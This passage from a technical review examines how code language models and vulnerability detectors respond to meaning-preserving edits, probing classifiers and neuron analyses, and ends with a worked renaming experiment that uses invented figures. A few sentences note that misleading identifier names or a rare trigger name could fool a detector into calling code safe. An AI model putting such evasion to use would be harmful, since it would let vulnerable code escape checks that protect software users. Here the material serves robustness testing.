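Palacio and colleagues emphasise that buggy code has an effect near zero on loss despite a strong association with it. For two of the three models, the distance between the loss distributions for buggy and fixed code is 0.67 to 0.73. They attribute this contrast to method length, which correlates strongly with loss. But a confounder must also differ between the groups, and their data show almost the same lengths for buggy and fixed code. The large distance may instead come from bootstrapping, which they used to illustrate the measure. If they compared averages of resampled data, then with 64,722 methods even a tiny difference between buggy and fixed code could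 produce two distributions that barely overlap.

The conclusion about layers has a different problem. Researchers choose the number of layers, so the metrics of the test programs can't influence it. In GPT-2, the number of layers had a correlation of 0.725 with the probability of block tokens, such as brackets, and Palacio and colleagues describe the effect of 0.018 as close to zero. If 0.018 is the change per layer, as is normal in linear regression, 18 more layers would raise the probability by 0.32.

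The Type II result is the most relevant to names, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The estimates came from only 666 methods. Recalculating them with the number of tokens as an instrument (a variable assumed to affect only the treatment) reduced them to between 0.0008 and 0.0018. Simulating an unmeasured confounder roughly halved the original estimates, though Palacio and colleagues call those estimates stable.

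Adjustment works only if the graph is correct and includes every important confounder, which no check of the estimate can guarantee. do_code explains how well a model predicts different kinds of code, but not which parts of a program the model uses for a prediction. When researchers can edit the programs, they can avoid most of these assumptions by comparing each program with its edited version.

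### Edits that preserve meaning

Renaming a local variable throughout a program changes the tokens but not what the program does. If a vulnerability detector's verdict then changes, the name must have affected it. Reformatting the code or reordering independent statements also preserves the program's behavior. A 2025 review, *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, cites several studies in which such edits made detectors less accurate.

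Recent language models are still sensitive to edits that leave a vulnerability unchanged. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), such edits lowered the F1 score for the models' reasoning by 26.7%, or by 14.5% when the prompts included guidance based on CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. These figures cover several kinds of edit, so they don't isolate the effect of names.

*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) isolated the effect of variable names on repair, but with very few programs. It took 10 vulnerabilities that existing models had repaired correctly and renamed the local variables. Depending on the model, 40% to 70% of the repairs then failed. In one case, changing `plenbytes` to `nbytes` made a model insert an irrelevant function call instead of the missing safety check. With 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval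 for a failure rate of 40% runs from 12% to 74%. Because the experiment started with only successful repairs, renaming could produce failures but not new successes.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of an edit. If, out of 1,000 verdicts, renaming makes 50 correct ones wrong and 50 wrong ones correct, accuracy stays the same although 10% of the verdicts changed. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports a milder case. After edits that included replacing parameter names with random tokens, precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) fell on the PrimeVul dataset while recall rose. The detector must therefore have flagged more vulnerable functions and more safe ones.

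Random names such as `xq7_f` make the result harder to interpret. They are unlike anything a programmer would write, so the verdict may change because of the strange new name rather than the loss of the old one. Names taken from other real programs reduce this problem. Misleading names, such as `is_safe` for a buffer length, instead test how easily someone could fool the detector.

### Looking inside the model

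A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of the code from another model's internal values. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) used one to look for syntax trees in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model trained with data-flow information. Their probe learns a linear transformation that makes the distance between two tokens' vectors match the number of edges between them in the tree. In `reverse_digits`, the `n` and `0` in the loop's condition are two edges apart, while that `n` and the `r` after `return` are five apart. Wan and colleagues found that the models' intermediate layers preserve the syntax tree's structure.

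A probe can be accurate just by memorising tokens. In Python, for example, the token `while` is always a keyword, so a probe only has to recognise it to label it correctly. *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses control tasks with randomly reassigned labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and most of its success could come from memorisation.

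Sharma and colleagues also ranked neurons by importance, grouped those with similar activity and trained probes on the few that remained. More than 95% of the neurons were redundant for tagging Python tokens, detecting defects and searching for code. CodeBERT has 9,216 neurons (768 in each of its 12 layers), so 5% of them would still be about 460. Some neurons seemed to have a specific role. For example, neuron 365 in layer 5 of CodeBERT responded to names.

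Here, "redundant" means only that the probe didn't need the neurons. The code model might still depend on them. Information can also be present inside a model without affecting its output. To show that a neuron matters, researchers have to change its activity and measure the effect across many programs. The CodeCircuit experiment used a similar approach to correct a binary search by suppressing an internal feature, but it covered only one program.

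### A worked example: does a detector rely on identifier names?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its vulnerability detector relies on identifier names. That question is too vague to test, so the company's researchers decide to measure how often the detector's prediction changes when they replace the names of local variables, parameters and the function itself. They define the population as C functions from projects that the detector did not see in training. All numbers below are invented.

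1. **Exploration.** The researchers compute attribution scores for 200 functions and group them by node type. Identifiers make up 40% of the tokens but receive 55% of the absolute attribution. This suggests that names matter more than their frequency alone would explain, but it doesn't show that changing them would change a verdict.
2. **Design.** Using the same 200 functions, they write a program that replaces names with ones from other projects and leaves library functions such as `memcpy` alone. They check that the edited code compiles and passes its tests. They also prepare a control edit that changes a similar number of tokens but no names, for example by turning `a < b` into `b > a`. If the detector's output varies between runs, they run it twice on unedited code to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.
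3. **Test.** They fix the procedure, then apply both edits separately to 1,000 new functions from other projects. No function from these projects appeared in the exploration set.

| Effect on the verdict | Functions |
|---|---|
| Both edits change it | 20 |
| Only renaming changes it | 160 |
| Only the control edit changes it | 20 |
| Neither edit changes it | 800 |

Renaming changes 18% of the verdicts and the control edit changes 4%, a difference of 14 percentage points. For paired results like these, the standard error is

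$$\sqrt{\frac{160 + 20 - (160 - 20)^2/1000}{1000^2}} \approx 0.0127$$

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 11.5 to 16.5 points if the functions are independent. Functions from the same project usually aren't independent, because they often share authors and naming habits. With 20 functions from each of 50 projects and a correlation of 0.1 within projects, the interval widens to roughly 10 to 18 points. Resampling whole projects instead of single functions is a practical way to estimate this wider interval.

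The researchers can now report that names affect the detector's verdicts and estimate how often. They should also report the results separately for vulnerable and safe functions, since missed vulnerabilities and false alarms have different consequences. In the 82% of functions whose verdicts stayed the same after renaming, the detector may still have used the names alongside other evidence that was enough to produce the same verdict.

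If renaming had changed none of the 1,000 verdicts, and the functions were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of changed verdicts would have been about 0.3%. That would support the claim that this kind of renaming rarely changes a verdict in these projects, but it wouldn't rule out a rare trigger, such as one particular function name that makes the detector treat any code as safe.
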